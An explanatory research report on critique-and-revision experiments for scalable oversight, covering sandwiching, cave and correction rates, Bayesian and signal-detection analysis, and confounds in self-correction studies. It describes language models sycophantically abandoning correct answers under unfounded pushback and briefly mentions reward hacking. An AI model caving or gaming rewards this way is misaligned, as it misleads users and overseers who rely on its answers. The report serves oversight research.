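# Critique and revision as evidence in scalable oversight experiments

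## How critique-and-revision experiments work and what they are meant to show

In a critique-and-revision experiment, a language model answers a question, receives a criticism of its answer and then answers again. Researchers use these experiments to study scalable oversight, the search for methods that let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check unaided. The overseer is whoever judges or criticises the answer, usually a person but sometimes a weaker model that the researchers trust.

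The problem arises from how developers train models. After learning from large quantities of text, a model goes through post-training, which includes supervised fine-tuning on example answers, optimisation toward preferred answers, and reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that scores well. Developers now seek much of their progress at this stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, which summarises that year's international expert report. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores depend on people comparing a model's responses, and OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) explains that this gets harder as the model's mistakes get subtler. Raters who miss an error may reward it. The likely result, according to OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), is a model whose answers look good to people but contain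 errors that people systematically overlook.

An overseer can fail from lack of time as completely as from lack of knowledge. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) expect the volume of AI-written code to overwhelm reviewers long before the code becomes too hard for an expert to understand. They note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code.

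### The protocol, step by step

The experimenters start with questions whose answers they know, and they hide these reference answers from the model and the overseer. The model gives a first answer. A critic then writes a critique, a message that alleges a specific fault in that answer. The critique is sound if the fault is real and unsound if it is not. The model reads the question, its first answer and the critique, then writes a revision, which may repeat the first answer. The experimenters then compare the first answer and the revision with the reference answer.

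Suppose a model is asked how many days February had in 1900 under the Gregorian calendar. The reference answer is 28, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. In one run, the model answers 29, reasoning that 1900 is divisible by four. The critic points out the stricter rule for century years, and the model thanks the critic and changes its answer to 28. In another run, the model answers 28 at first. The critic objects that 1900 was a leap year because it is divisible by four, and the model apologises for the oversight and changes its answer to 29.

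Without the reference answer, these transcripts are hard to tell apart because each contains a specific objection, a polite concession and a new answer. An overseer who remembers only the rule about division by four would find the mistaken revision more convincing.

Researchers score the transcripts using two rates. The correction rate, *c*, is the share of initially wrong answers that become right after pushback. The cave rate, *k*, is the share of initially right answers that become wrong after pushback. Pushback means any message that disputes an answer, with or without reasons. If *a* is the model's accuracy on its first answers, its accuracy after revision is *a*(1 − *k*) + (1 − *a*)*c*. For example, if a model initially gets 60 of 100 questions right, a cave rate of 10% makes six of those answers wrong, and a correction rate of 40% makes 16 of the other 40 right, so it finishes with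 70 right. A model that also starts with 60 right, never caves and corrects a quarter of its errors finishes with 70 too. The final score alone doesn't show this difference, which matters to a person deciding whether to trust a revised answer.

### Sycophancy and the response to pushback

Sycophancy means moving toward what a user says or seems to want without new evidence. The model that gave up its answer of 28 may have been sycophantic, or the bad argument may have persuaded it. One transcript isn't enough to tell which.

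Researchers who measure sycophancy use nearly the same conversation. According to *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), in most of these tests the model answers, receives pushback and answers again. The pushback may be weaker than a critique. It can be a bare challenge such as "Are you sure?", which gives no reason and no alternative answer, or an opposing opinion, which asserts a different answer without evidence. The larger difference is that a changed answer normally counts against the model in a sycophancy test, whereas in an oversight experiment it is often the result the researchers want.

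*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) explains that the SycEval benchmark calls a change from a right answer to a wrong one "regressive sycophancy" and a change from wrong to right "progressive sycophancy". The second label fits oversight experiments badly, since a model that yields to a sound critique has received new evidence. It fits better where the user has offered only an opinion that happened to be correct. Whether the two kinds of change reflect one underlying tendency seems to depend on the test conditions. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) concludes that they behave like one tendency when a model cannot finish its reasoning and like separate tendencies when it can.

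Post-training can change how readily a model changes its answer when criticized without changing its factual knowledge. Two versions of one model might therefore revise an answer about leap years differently after the same critique, even though their knowledge of leap years is the same.

### Who writes the critique

The critique can come from the answering model, from another model or from a person, and the choice determines whose abilities the experiment tests.

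In self-critique, the model looks for faults in its own answer and then revises it. No overseer intervenes, so a good score shows what the model can do with knowledge it already has. Part of OpenAI's 2022 work on summaries used self-critique, as did the first phase of Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model using a written set of principles.

When the critic is a separate model, researchers can train and measure it on its own. OpenAI did this with CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 that looks for errors in code written by ChatGPT. Human trainers inserted bugs into the code and wrote feedback as if they had just caught them, so they could easily tell whether a later critique had found the bug. CriticGPT's critiques went to human reviewers, and OpenAI reports that reviewers who had them outperformed unassisted reviewers 60% of the time. The critiques did not go back to ChatGPT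 for immediate revision, so any improvement in ChatGPT would have to come later, through better ratings in training.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) makes critique part of the training process. RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI system supplies the feedback, and reward hacking means getting high scores without doing the task well. The model learns both to solve mathematical problems and to criticise solutions, and the paper's main result is that adding the critique turn reduces reward hacking. This is a research result, and the paper does not claim that any company trains its products this way.

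Human critics bring their own knowledge, and the gaps in that knowledge, to the experiment. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) let participants question a chat assistant however they liked. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* replaces the person with a fixed script. This makes the runs comparable, but the same objections follow right and wrong answers, so the script cannot test an overseer's judgement about when to object.

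### Sandwiching

Testing whether people can supervise a system that knows more than they do requires someone who can tell whether the supervision worked. Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to do this in 2021, called sandwiching, which Irving and Askell had anticipated in 2019, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes. Researchers choose a task on which the model is more capable than typical people but less capable than experts. Non-experts oversee the model, and the experts take no part until the end, when they judge the outcome.

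Medical advice is the standard example. People without clinical training try to get reliably good advice from a model, and they are not allowed to consult clinicians or medical textbooks. Clinicians then assess the results. Bowman and colleagues exclude even material that experts wrote beforehand, because the non-experts represent a future public that may have no one to consult who knows more than the model.

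The full design has two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts work on the model until they are convinced that it performs well, and the experts then check whether they were right. In the outer loop, the researchers change the oversight method and repeat the inner loop. They are looking for a method that lets non-experts succeed on the first attempt, before any expert feedback, across many tasks and with increasingly capable models.

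Bowman and colleagues relaxed this design in two ways that suit critique-and-revision experiments. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and an existing answer key replaced the experts and supplied the hidden reference answer. An answer key is cheap and quick to apply, but it limits the research to questions with settled answers. It also does not measure how well an expert could have done with the same model, which is the natural upper limit for any oversight method.

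More recent work has also replaced people in the other roles. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, asked whether non-experts could guide a model to write a professional requirements document for a website. Their system split the task into a tree of small decisions and collected the user's preferences on each before the model wrote the document, so the user influenced the work earlier than in critique and revision. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the writer, the share of the user's requirements that the document met rose from 0.359 after ordinary conversation to 0.554. But in the main experiment of 37 cases, one language model played the non-expert user and another scored the documents against requirements that a language model had compiled from real websites. Human users and human judges appeared only in additional tests. The gain is therefore mostly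 evidence about simulated overseers, and how far it applies to people depends on how accurate the simulation is.

### Three conclusions from one revision

When the model in the invented example changes its answer from 29 to 28, an observer may conclude that the first answer was wrong, that the critic was good, or that this way of supervising will also work on stronger models. Any one of these conclusions can be true even if the others are false, and each raises a different question of validity.

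Concluding from a changed answer that the first answer was wrong depends on construct validity, meaning that a measure captures what it is supposed to measure. Here the measure is a change of answer, and it is supposed to indicate an error. During the experiment, the reference answer reveals the error, so nobody has to infer it. People have to infer it later, when they use the protocol on questions that have no reference answer and can go only on the model's reaction. The experiment is informative about those questions if changes of answer track errors. If the model also gives up the correct answer, 28, when someone presses it, its changes track the pressure rather than errors.

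Whether the critic deserves credit for an improvement is a question of internal validity, meaning whether the supposed cause produced the effect. Suppose the critic had complained only about the model's punctuation, and the model, on its second try, recalled the rule for century years. The revision would correct the first answer, but the critique would have contributed only an occasion to try again. *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026), a study in which one model reviews another's mathematics, therefore reports separately whether the problem was solved and what happened between the critique and the next answer. Among cases where the evaluator had verified that the feedback was useful, it counts how often the answer carried forward then changed. The paper acknowledges that such a change is necessary but not sufficient for the solver to have used the feedback.

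External validity concerns whether a result holds beyond the models, questions and people in the study. Scalable oversight is intended for systems that do not yet exist, so its researchers depend on external validity more than most experimenters do. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that current systems differ from future ones in many important ways, and they claim only that success in sandwiching would suggest that a method is likely to cope with stronger systems in some respects. The range of tasks studied also limits external validity. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) calls the evidence for debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge, primarily theoretical. It finds that the evidence for supervising individual reasoning steps comes mainly from mathematics and code, whereas open-ended work often has no checkable answer at each step. It considers it premature to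 rank these methods for agents in production.

### Use in practice

Bodkin and colleagues go further, writing in their review of related work that "there is no documented case" of frontier laboratories using scalable oversight protocols in production. Their claim is about such protocols in general, and public documents contradict it most directly for critique and revision.

The clearest counterexample is OpenAI's AI code reviewer. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that it reviews every pull request, or proposed change to a codebase, inside the company. As of October 2025 it also handled more than 100,000 external pull requests a day. Someone submits code, the reviewer comments on it, and the submitter may change it, which is recognisably critique and revision. Submitters change their code in response to 52.7% of comments. In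 a talk with the same title, Trębacz presented the work as "scalable oversight in practice".

The deployed system has no hidden reference answer. When an author changes code in response to a comment, often with help from OpenAI's coding model, the change shows that the author accepted the comment but not that the comment was correct. Trębacz and colleagues also report that fewer merged changes need later bug fixes, which is closer to a measure of success, but they give no figure. They call over-reliance a serious risk because teams may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee. The reviewer and the code generator use the same underlying model, so the arrangement does not test whether a less knowledgeable overseer can supervise a more knowledgeable system.

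Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2023), published when Claude was already publicly available, states that the company trained the model to critique and revise its own responses, and it calls this method, Constitutional AI, a successful example of scalable oversight. Bodkin and colleagues quote two definitions of scalable oversight. Constitutional AI fits the one about making effective use of limited human oversight, because people wrote the principles and AI provided the feedback. It fits poorly with the other, which concerns supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills, because the Claude of 2023 did not outperform people to that extent.

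It is less clear whether the practice continues. Fortune (2026) still described Claude's training as critique and revision in January. But Anthropic said in its own announcement that month that its approach had "evolved significantly" since 2023, and it listed synthetic conversations, responses and rankings without naming a critique step. It is also unclear whether raters ever used CriticGPT. OpenAI said in 2024 that it was beginning to integrate such models into its RLHF rating process. Trębacz and colleagues wrote in 2025 that CriticGPT had not been suitable for deployment in practice, but that remark was about code review.

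The claim by Bodkin and colleagues is too broad, because a frontier laboratory does run a critique-and-revision loop in production and calls it scalable oversight. A narrower version still holds, since none of these documents describes a production system in which overseers who know less than the model supervise it using a protocol checked against expert judgement.

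## What a changed or unchanged answer says about the first answer

An overseer who sees a model change or repeat its answer wants to know whether the first answer was correct. How much the model's reaction reveals depends on the accuracy of its first answers (*a*), its cave rate (*k*) and its correction rate (*c*). Once experimenters have estimated all three, the overseer can use them on questions without reference answers, as long as the model reacts there as it did in the experiment.

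### When pushback raises accuracy

Subtracting *a* from the accuracy after revision, *a*(1 − *k*) + (1 − *a*)*c*, leaves the change that pushback produced:

(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

The first term is the share of all questions on which the model corrected a wrong answer, and the second is the share on which it changed a right answer to a wrong one. Accuracy rises when the first term is larger, that is, when *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*), which *Room to Reconsider* calls the break-even accuracy. A model that already does well on a test has many right answers to lose and few wrong ones to correct, so revision with the same two rates can raise accuracy on a hard test and lower it on an easy one.

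The researchers tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, and followed each answer with a bare challenge. With room for long replies, the model had a first-answer accuracy of 66.0%, a cave rate of 13.6% and a correction rate of 43.2%. Repairs were therefore 0.340 × 0.432, or 14.7% of all questions, and losses were 0.660 × 0.136, or 9.0%. The difference is the 5.7-point gain the paper reports, although the gain disappeared when the researchers cut replies short. The break-even accuracy is 0.432/0.568, or 76%, ten points above the model's first-answer accuracy.

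The formula always matches the data used to calculate its rates, so this agreement doesn't confirm a theory. The formula makes a prediction only when the rates are applied to new questions, and that prediction can be badly wrong. The same model scored 85.9% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. With the MMLU rates, the formula predicts that pushback would lower its score there by 5.6 points. The score actually rose by 3.9 points, because the model abandoned only 3.6% of its right answers and corrected 49.6% of its wrong ones. An overseer who wants to use *k* and *c* has to measure them on questions much like the ones at hand.

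### What one revision reveals

Bayes' rule gives the probability of an explanation after some evidence has come in, by comparing how often each explanation would produce that evidence. It is simplest to apply to questions with two options, where a model that changes a wrong answer must land on the right one. The model changes a share (1 − *a*)*c* of all answers from wrong to right and a share *ak* from right to wrong. The chance that a changed answer was wrong at first is therefore

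(1 − *a*)*c* / [(1 − *a*)*c* + *ak*]

and the chance that a held answer, one the model repeats after pushback, is right is

*a*(1 − *k*) / [*a*(1 − *k*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*)].

Three hypothetical models each answer 70% of two-option questions correctly at first. When challenged, Model A responds fairly well, Model B keeps its answers, as some kinds of training teach models to do, and Model C readily changes its answers.

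| Model | Cave rate | Correction rate | Share of answers changed | Final accuracy | Chance that a changed answer was wrong | Chance that a held answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.044 | 0.716 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.84 |

In 1,000 questions, A starts with 700 right answers. It changes 70 of them to wrong answers and corrects 150 of the 300 wrong ones. Of the 220 answers it changes, 150 were originally wrong, a proportion of 0.68. B changes only 44 answers, but 30 of those were originally wrong, so a change by B is exactly as strong a sign of error as a change by A. B's final accuracy is still more than six percentage points lower because it changes so few answers.

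The models rank differently when compared by how often their held answers are right. Before any pushback, the overseer should give each answer a 70% chance of being right. When B repeats its answer, that chance rises only to 72%, since B repeats nearly all its answers. When C repeats its answer, the chance rises to 84%, the highest of the three, even though pushback did not improve C's overall accuracy. An overseer could therefore use C well by keeping its held answers and sending the changed ones to an expert, but the final score does not measure this benefit.

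A changed answer is evidence that the first answer was wrong, and the strength of that evidence depends on the ratio *c*/*k*, which is 5 for A and B and 2.3 for C. A held answer is evidence that the first answer was right, with a strength that depends on (1 − *k*)/(1 − *c*), which is 1.8 for A, 1.1 for B and 2.3 for C. Final accuracy depends on these ratios, the starting accuracy and the number of changes, so it cannot replace either ratio. On two-option questions, however, it does show whether a changed answer was more likely than not wrong at first, because pushback raises accuracy exactly when that is so. C starts at its break-even accuracy of 0.70, so its gains and losses cancel, and a changed answer is equally likely to have been right or wrong at first.

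The starting accuracy should describe only the answers that the overseer challenges. If the overseer challenges only answers that look doubtful, half of them may be wrong. If the model's two rates stay the same on that set, the chance that an answer A changed was originally wrong is 0.83 instead of 0.68.

Repeated challenges add less evidence than the formula suggests, because a model can repeat an error for the same reason it made it. If each repetition by A counted as independent evidence, four in a row would raise the chance that its answer is right from 0.70 to 0.96. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) followed 81 wrong short answers that Qwen2.5-7B had repeated once when asked again. The model corrected two of them when asked through the fifth turn, and none in a new chat.

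### Questions with more than two options

When there are more than two options, a wrong answer can become another wrong answer. Let *w* be the share of initially wrong answers that do so. These changes don't affect final accuracy, but they change what we can infer about the first answer from a revision. In the two Bayesian formulas, *c* + *w* replaces *c*, since both kinds of change begin with an error.

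Suppose that model A also replaces 20% of its wrong answers with different wrong ones. The chance that a changed answer was wrong at first rises from 0.68 to 0.75, and the chance that an unchanged answer is right rises from 0.81 to 0.88. But the chance that the new answer is right falls from 0.68 to 0.54. A change is therefore stronger evidence against the first answer, but the overseer has less reason to accept the new one.

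With more answer options, the cave rate also looks worse compared with the correction rate. If a model abandons answers at random on four-option questions and picks blindly among the other three, every change to a right answer makes it wrong, but on average only a third of the changes to wrong answers make them right. Its cave rate will be three times its correction rate, even though it is equally likely to abandon right and wrong answers. The break-even accuracy for such a model is 25%, the same as guessing.

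Open-ended questions widen this gap, because almost any change to a right answer produces a wrong one. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) challenged two models on trivia questions with four scripted messages, none of which named another answer. When the models had been right, Qwen2.5-1.5B switched to a wrong answer in 41.8% of cases and Llama-3.2-1B in 43.1%. When they had been wrong, they switched to the right answer in only 12.5% and 14.0% of cases. Aamir and Bin Adil acknowledge that the two rates are not directly comparable, since each question has many wrong answers and only one right one.

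The loss of accuracy is still real. At those rates, the break-even accuracy is about 23% for Qwen and just under 25% for Llama, below the 46.6% and 56.0% of questions they answered correctly in an initial screening. The repair rates are rough because each comes from 34 questions, each asked in four ways. Both models are also very small by current standards.

The study also counts separately the cases where a model withdraws a right answer without giving another. Llama did this in 8.2% of cases and Qwen in 1.4%. A withdrawal fits neither "changed" nor "held", because it casts doubt on the first answer but doesn't replace it. Counting withdrawals as caving raises the measured cave rate.

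### Sensitivity and readiness to change

A model's cave rate can fall because the model has become better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, or because it has become less likely to change any answer. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the study of perception, separates these possibilities. Its classic example is a radar operator looking for aircraft on a noisy screen. An operator who reports every flicker will catch more aircraft than a cautious colleague but also raise more false alarms, even though both may see equally well. Working out who sees better requires both the hit rate and the false alarm rate of each operator.

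In a revision experiment the thing to detect is an error in the first answer, and changing the answer is the report. On two-option questions the correction rate is therefore the hit rate and the cave rate is the false-alarm rate. The theory assumes that pushback produces some level of doubt about each answer, that this level varies along a bell curve, and that the curve for wrong answers sits higher than the curve for right ones. The model changes its answer when the doubt passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations:

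*d*′ = *z*(*c*) − *z*(*k*)

Here *z* converts a proportion into the matching position on a standard bell curve. The threshold is −[*z*(*c*) + *z*(*k*)]/2. Zero is neutral, and higher values mean greater reluctance to change the answer.

Model A has a sensitivity of 1.28, B of 0.77 and C of 1.05. So C distinguishes its errors from its right answers better than B does, even though B has the higher final accuracy. C's threshold is neutral (0), but because 70% of its first answers are right, it would do better with some reluctance to change them. B's threshold of 1.67 is too strict. With the best threshold and the same sensitivity, C's final accuracy would rise from 0.70 to about 0.75, while B's would reach only about 0.72. These projections assume bell curves of equal width, and a single pair of rates can't test that assumption. To test it, researchers would have to vary the model's readiness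 to change and see whether both rates move as the theory predicts.

*Room to Reconsider* reports an experiment that altered Qwen3-4B's internal activations during the second turn, a technique called steering, and read off the model's final answer without letting it reason. One setting cut the cave rate from 6.1% to zero, but it also cut the correction rate from 13.8% to 1.5% and left accuracy unchanged. Anyone measuring only the cave rate would have concluded that steering had fixed the problem.

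The researchers then applied the steering only where a classifier predicted that the first answer was right. In some versions, they also steered the remaining cases in the opposite direction. Accuracy rose by at most 0.4 points. It rose by 6.9 points when they gave the system the correct label for each first answer, so the method lacked information about which answers to protect. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that efforts to reduce sycophancy make a model less responsive to context in general unless developers decide explicitly how much weight it should give to what users tell it.

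When models change wrong answers more often than right ones, much of the difference probably comes from confidence. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found consistently more sycophancy when the model's original answer was wrong, and suggests that models are easier to sway when they lack confidence. But wrong answers are more common on hard questions, so a model could change them more often because the questions are hard, not because it has noticed an error. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* makes the general point that sorting answers by correctness cannot control for such differences. An overseer can still use a change as a warning sign, but shouldn't assume the model found a mistake. Low confidence also doesn't explain all caving. With long replies, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the right answers it had given with at least 90% confidence.

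### How far pushback should move a model

The cave and correction rates record a model's final answer, but not whether the message it received justified a change. That depends on how sure the model was and how reliable the objector is. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, fixed both so they could calculate the proper response.

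The researchers mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, which chose between two possible latitudes for a city. They calculated its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two options. A second message then presented advice from a fictional language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The researchers could make this adviser agree, disagree or give no answer. They also either showed Gemma its first answer or hid it. Hiding it wouldn't have been possible with human participants, who remember what they said.

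Gemma changed its answer after opposing advice in 85.0% of cases when it could not see its first answer, and in 39.2% when it could. The questions and advice were the same, so a cave rate depends on the set-up as well as the model. Critique-and-revision experiments normally leave the first answer in view, so the lower figure is more relevant to them. Seeing the first answer also influenced Gemma when the adviser gave no answer. Gemma never changed its answer in that condition, and its confidence rose although it had learned nothing new.

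Advice that opposed the first answer also shifted Gemma's confidence too much. When the first answer was hidden, opposing advice shifted confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule prescribes, compared with 1.1 times for supporting advice. When the answer was visible, the figure for opposing advice was 2.0, after correcting for the boost in confidence from seeing the answer.

On a two-option question, a Bayesian reasoner switches only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. An adviser with a stated accuracy of 50% is no better than chance, so its advice should never change an answer. Yet with its first answer hidden, Gemma switched more often than not after such advice whenever its confidence was below 77%. For advisers with stated accuracies of 60% and 70%, the thresholds were 92% and 96%. A change after such unreliable advice is only weak evidence about the first answer,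 but it is some evidence, because Gemma switched less often when it was more confident.

When Gemma's first answer was visible, its attachment to that answer partly offset its oversensitivity to criticism. After opposing advice, its confidence was on average 0.09 above the Bayesian value with the answer visible and 0.30 below it with the answer hidden. Kumaran and colleagues found the same attachment in GPT-4o and o1-preview, both from 2024. The results show that these biases can coexist, but their size needs to be measured again in current models.

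In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) applied a Bayesian standard to questions without agreed answers, such as whether an action is moral or how a negotiation will end. They asked each model for the probability of an outcome given some evidence, and compared it with the value that Bayes' rule yields from the model's other probability estimates. They then repeated the request with an added opinion, attributed either to a third party or to the user. The opinion came with the question, so the model had no first answer to revise. Anyone's opinion may be evidence, so they measured sycophancy by how much further the model's estimate moved when the opinion was the user's rather than a third party's.

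All the models shifted more for the user than for a third party, but by very different amounts. On a log-odds scale, the additional shift was 0.62 for Llama 3.2 3B, enough to move an estimate from 50% to about 65%, and 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5, enough to move it from 50% to about 52%. GPT-4o-mini shifted by 0.32 for a third party and another 0.08 for the user. Without the third-party condition, its whole shift would have looked like sycophancy.

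Whether the user's opinion made the estimates less rational depended on the initial estimates. Claude Haiku 4.5's error rose by 0.032 where it had already overreacted to the evidence and fell by 0.091 where it had underreacted, and the overall change was close to zero. The rise is partly arithmetic, since raising an estimate that is already too high must increase its error. Atwell and colleagues treat the fall as an accident rather than better reasoning.

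Their error measure has two limits as a guide for overseers. It gives the added opinion no weight as evidence, because the Bayesian target doesn't change when someone voices the opinion. It also tests whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other, which they can be even when they are wrong.

### Tests that challenge only right answers

In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London published a report on AI and climate information. For part of it, researchers tested whether 15 models would abandon established facts under pushback. They started with answers the models had got right, then applied pressure by disagreeing, posing as experts and arguing from made-up evidence (Illingworth, 2026, *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*). According to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims*, models answered about 90% of straightforward climate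 questions correctly, but accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points when users repeatedly disputed correct answers.

News outlets disagree about what the most quoted figure measures. Hindustan Times' *Most AI models abandon climate facts at 1st sign of user pushback* reports that models moved away from correct facts "eight out of 10 times" when users mildly disagreed. IBTimes UK reports that, of the cases in which a model ended up with an incorrect answer, eight in ten shifted at the first mild objection. The second reading fits the other numbers better. If models had dropped 80% of their right answers, accuracy would have fallen by 70 points or more, unless the 80% and accuracy figures come from different sets of questions.

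On that reading, the cave rate was roughly one third, which is high enough to show that this kind of pushback lowers accuracy on easy questions. If 90% of first answers were right, accuracy would fall by about 20 points even if the models corrected every error. That conclusion doesn't carry over to harder questions. If only half of the first answers were right, accuracy would rise as long as the models corrected more than one third of their errors, and the experiment did not measure how many they corrected.

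Interpreting a changed answer also requires the correction rate. If half of the first answers are right, as in the earlier case, and there are two options, a correction rate of 5% would mean that only 13% of changed answers were wrong to begin with. At the same cave rate, a correction rate of 90% would raise that share to 73%.

A one-sided test also rewards stubbornness. It would rank model B first among the three invented models, and a program that ignored every message would beat B with a perfect score. Illingworth ran a small test of the same kind, with 27 conversations about three false climate claims. Claude and Gemini opened every reply by saying the claim was still false, whereas ChatGPT stopped saying so in five of its nine conversations. Firmness was the right response to those claims, but no user raised a sound objection, so the test can't show whether Claude and Gemini would have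 accepted one.

Counting every change as a failure creates a similar problem even when a test includes warranted corrections. *FIGS* (2026) examined SYCON-Bench, which records whether a model keeps its position through five rounds of scripted pushback. In scenarios where the user's correction was warranted, 14 of the 25 changes were correct updates, but the benchmark gave them the same label as capitulation. Some newer work avoids this by reporting correction and capitulation as separate rates, including, according to *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, the SycoBench-600 benchmark and a 2026 study by Qu and colleagues.

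## Whether the critique caused the improvement

The correction rate does not show why a model corrected its errors. In the leap-year example, the model may have changed its answer from 29 to 28 because the critic explained the rule for century years, but it could also have reached 28 in four other ways.

Suppose a model says that February has 29 days in a particular year, then correctly changes its answer to 28 after a critique. It may only have needed another attempt, since models usually choose their words with some randomness and one that answers 29 may answer 28 on a second try. It may have benefited from more computation, since each extra round gives it more text in which to work the problem out. The procedure may have leaked information, for example if the experimenters used the reference answer to decide which answers to challenge. Or the model may have learned from the critique only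 that 29 was wrong. Because February has either 28 or 29 days, that would be enough to give the right answer without knowing the leap-year rule.

Each explanation calls for its own comparison:

| Rival explanation | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Another attempt | Ask the model to answer or revise again, on the same questions, without a critique |
| More computation | Spend the same computing cost on extra answers without a critique, and choose among them by the same rule (the resampling baseline) |
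| Leaked information | Keep the reference answer and any extra instructions out of the revision step, or supply them to the comparison as well |
| A signal that something is wrong | In exactly the same cases, replace the critique with a bare statement that the answer is wrong |

Only an improvement that survives all four comparisons is evidence that the critique's content helped.

### Regression to the mean

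If people pick out cases because they went badly and measure them again, the second result is usually better, even if nobody has intervened. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It happens because bad results are often partly due to bad luck, which tends not to recur.

Suppose a test has 50 easy questions, which a model answers correctly 90% of the time, and 50 hard ones, which it answers correctly 30% of the time. On the first pass, it gets 45 easy and 15 hard questions right. The experimenter then asks the 40 questions it got wrong, five easy and 35 hard, again in new conversations, with no critique and no hint of an error. On average, the model now gets 4.5 of the easy ones and 10.5 of the hard ones right, so its score on those 40 questions rises from zero to 37.5% just from answering them a second time.

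If the experimenter keeps the 60 right answers and adds the 15 repairs, the total rises to 75. If the experimenter asks all 100 questions again, the model also loses 15 of its right answers, and the total stays at 60. Answering again therefore has a correction rate of 0.375 and a cave rate of 0.25, which puts the break-even accuracy at 0.60, the model's starting accuracy. The same is true of any model that produces its second answers in the same way as its first, because its gains and losses cancel over the whole test, however large they are.

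Now suppose that the model receives critiques and corrects half of the 40 wrong answers. The critiques account for at most 12.5 percentage points of that correction rate, the amount by which 50% exceeds 37.5%. An experimenter who challenges only wrong answers and reports only the correction rate cannot know this. To find out, the experimenter can have the model retry the same wrongly answered questions without a critique, or have it revise every answer, right or wrong.

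The size of the effect depends on how much a model's answers vary. It disappeared for the repeated errors in Tran's study, none of which the model corrected in a new chat.

### Leaks from reference answers and instructions

By 2023 several papers had reported that language models could correct their own reasoning. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that some of these gains depended on the reference answers. In the procedure they examined, a model answers a question, then reviews its answer for problems and answers again, for at most two rounds. The earlier experimenters had compared each answer with the reference and stopped as soon as the model was right. A right answer therefore never went through a review, so the cave rate was zero by design and accuracy could only stay the same or rise.

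Huang and colleagues repeated the procedure first with the reference answers and then without them, when the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. They used GSM8K (school mathematics problems), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions on everyday knowledge), and HotpotQA (questions that each require several facts).

| Model and test | Accuracy of first answer (%) | Reference answer decides when to stop (%) | Two rounds without the reference answer (%) |
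|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Every gain turned into a loss. Some of the losses are too small to mean much, since the HotpotQA set had only 100 questions and GPT-4 answered samples of 200 from the other two sets. But the gains are clearly no evidence that the models could find their own errors. With the reference answers, GPT-3.5 repaired 57% of its errors on CommonSenseQA. Those questions have five options, so guessing at random among the untried options would repair half of the errors in two rounds.

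In an oversight experiment, a human critic can also leak information about the reference answers. A critic who has seen them will object mainly to wrong answers, so the model's accuracy will rise even if the objections have no substance. This is one reason to hide the reference answers from the overseer as well as from the model.

A critique step can also improve the output by giving the model instructions that the original prompt left unclear. Self-Refine, a 2023 method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own text, had done well on a task that required a passage using 20 to 30 given concepts. Huang and colleagues noticed that the original request did not clearly ask for all of the concepts, but the feedback step conveyed this requirement by telling the model to look for missing ones. When they reran the original prompts, revision raised the share of concepts included from 53.0%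 to 61.1%. When they put the requirement in the first request, the first draft included 81.8%, and revision lowered this to 75.1%.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose a general rule for this problem in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey of work up to May 2024. They say that an experiment on improving a model's answers should start from the best answers the model could have given with the information available to the reviser. If the reviser can use a search engine, for example, the model should have had one for its first answer. They allow an exception for tools that only work on a finished answer, such as a program that runs the model's code and reports errors. They reject designs that use reference answers, because such methods can't be used on questions whose answers are unknown.

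### Revision without a critique

The simplest control is to show the model its first answer and ask for a better one without any criticism. Researchers call this direct refinement or direct revision. It is often a better control for a critique experiment than a fresh conversation, because the model can see its first answer in both conditions. Kumaran and colleagues found that a model is much less likely to change its answer when it can see the one it gave first.

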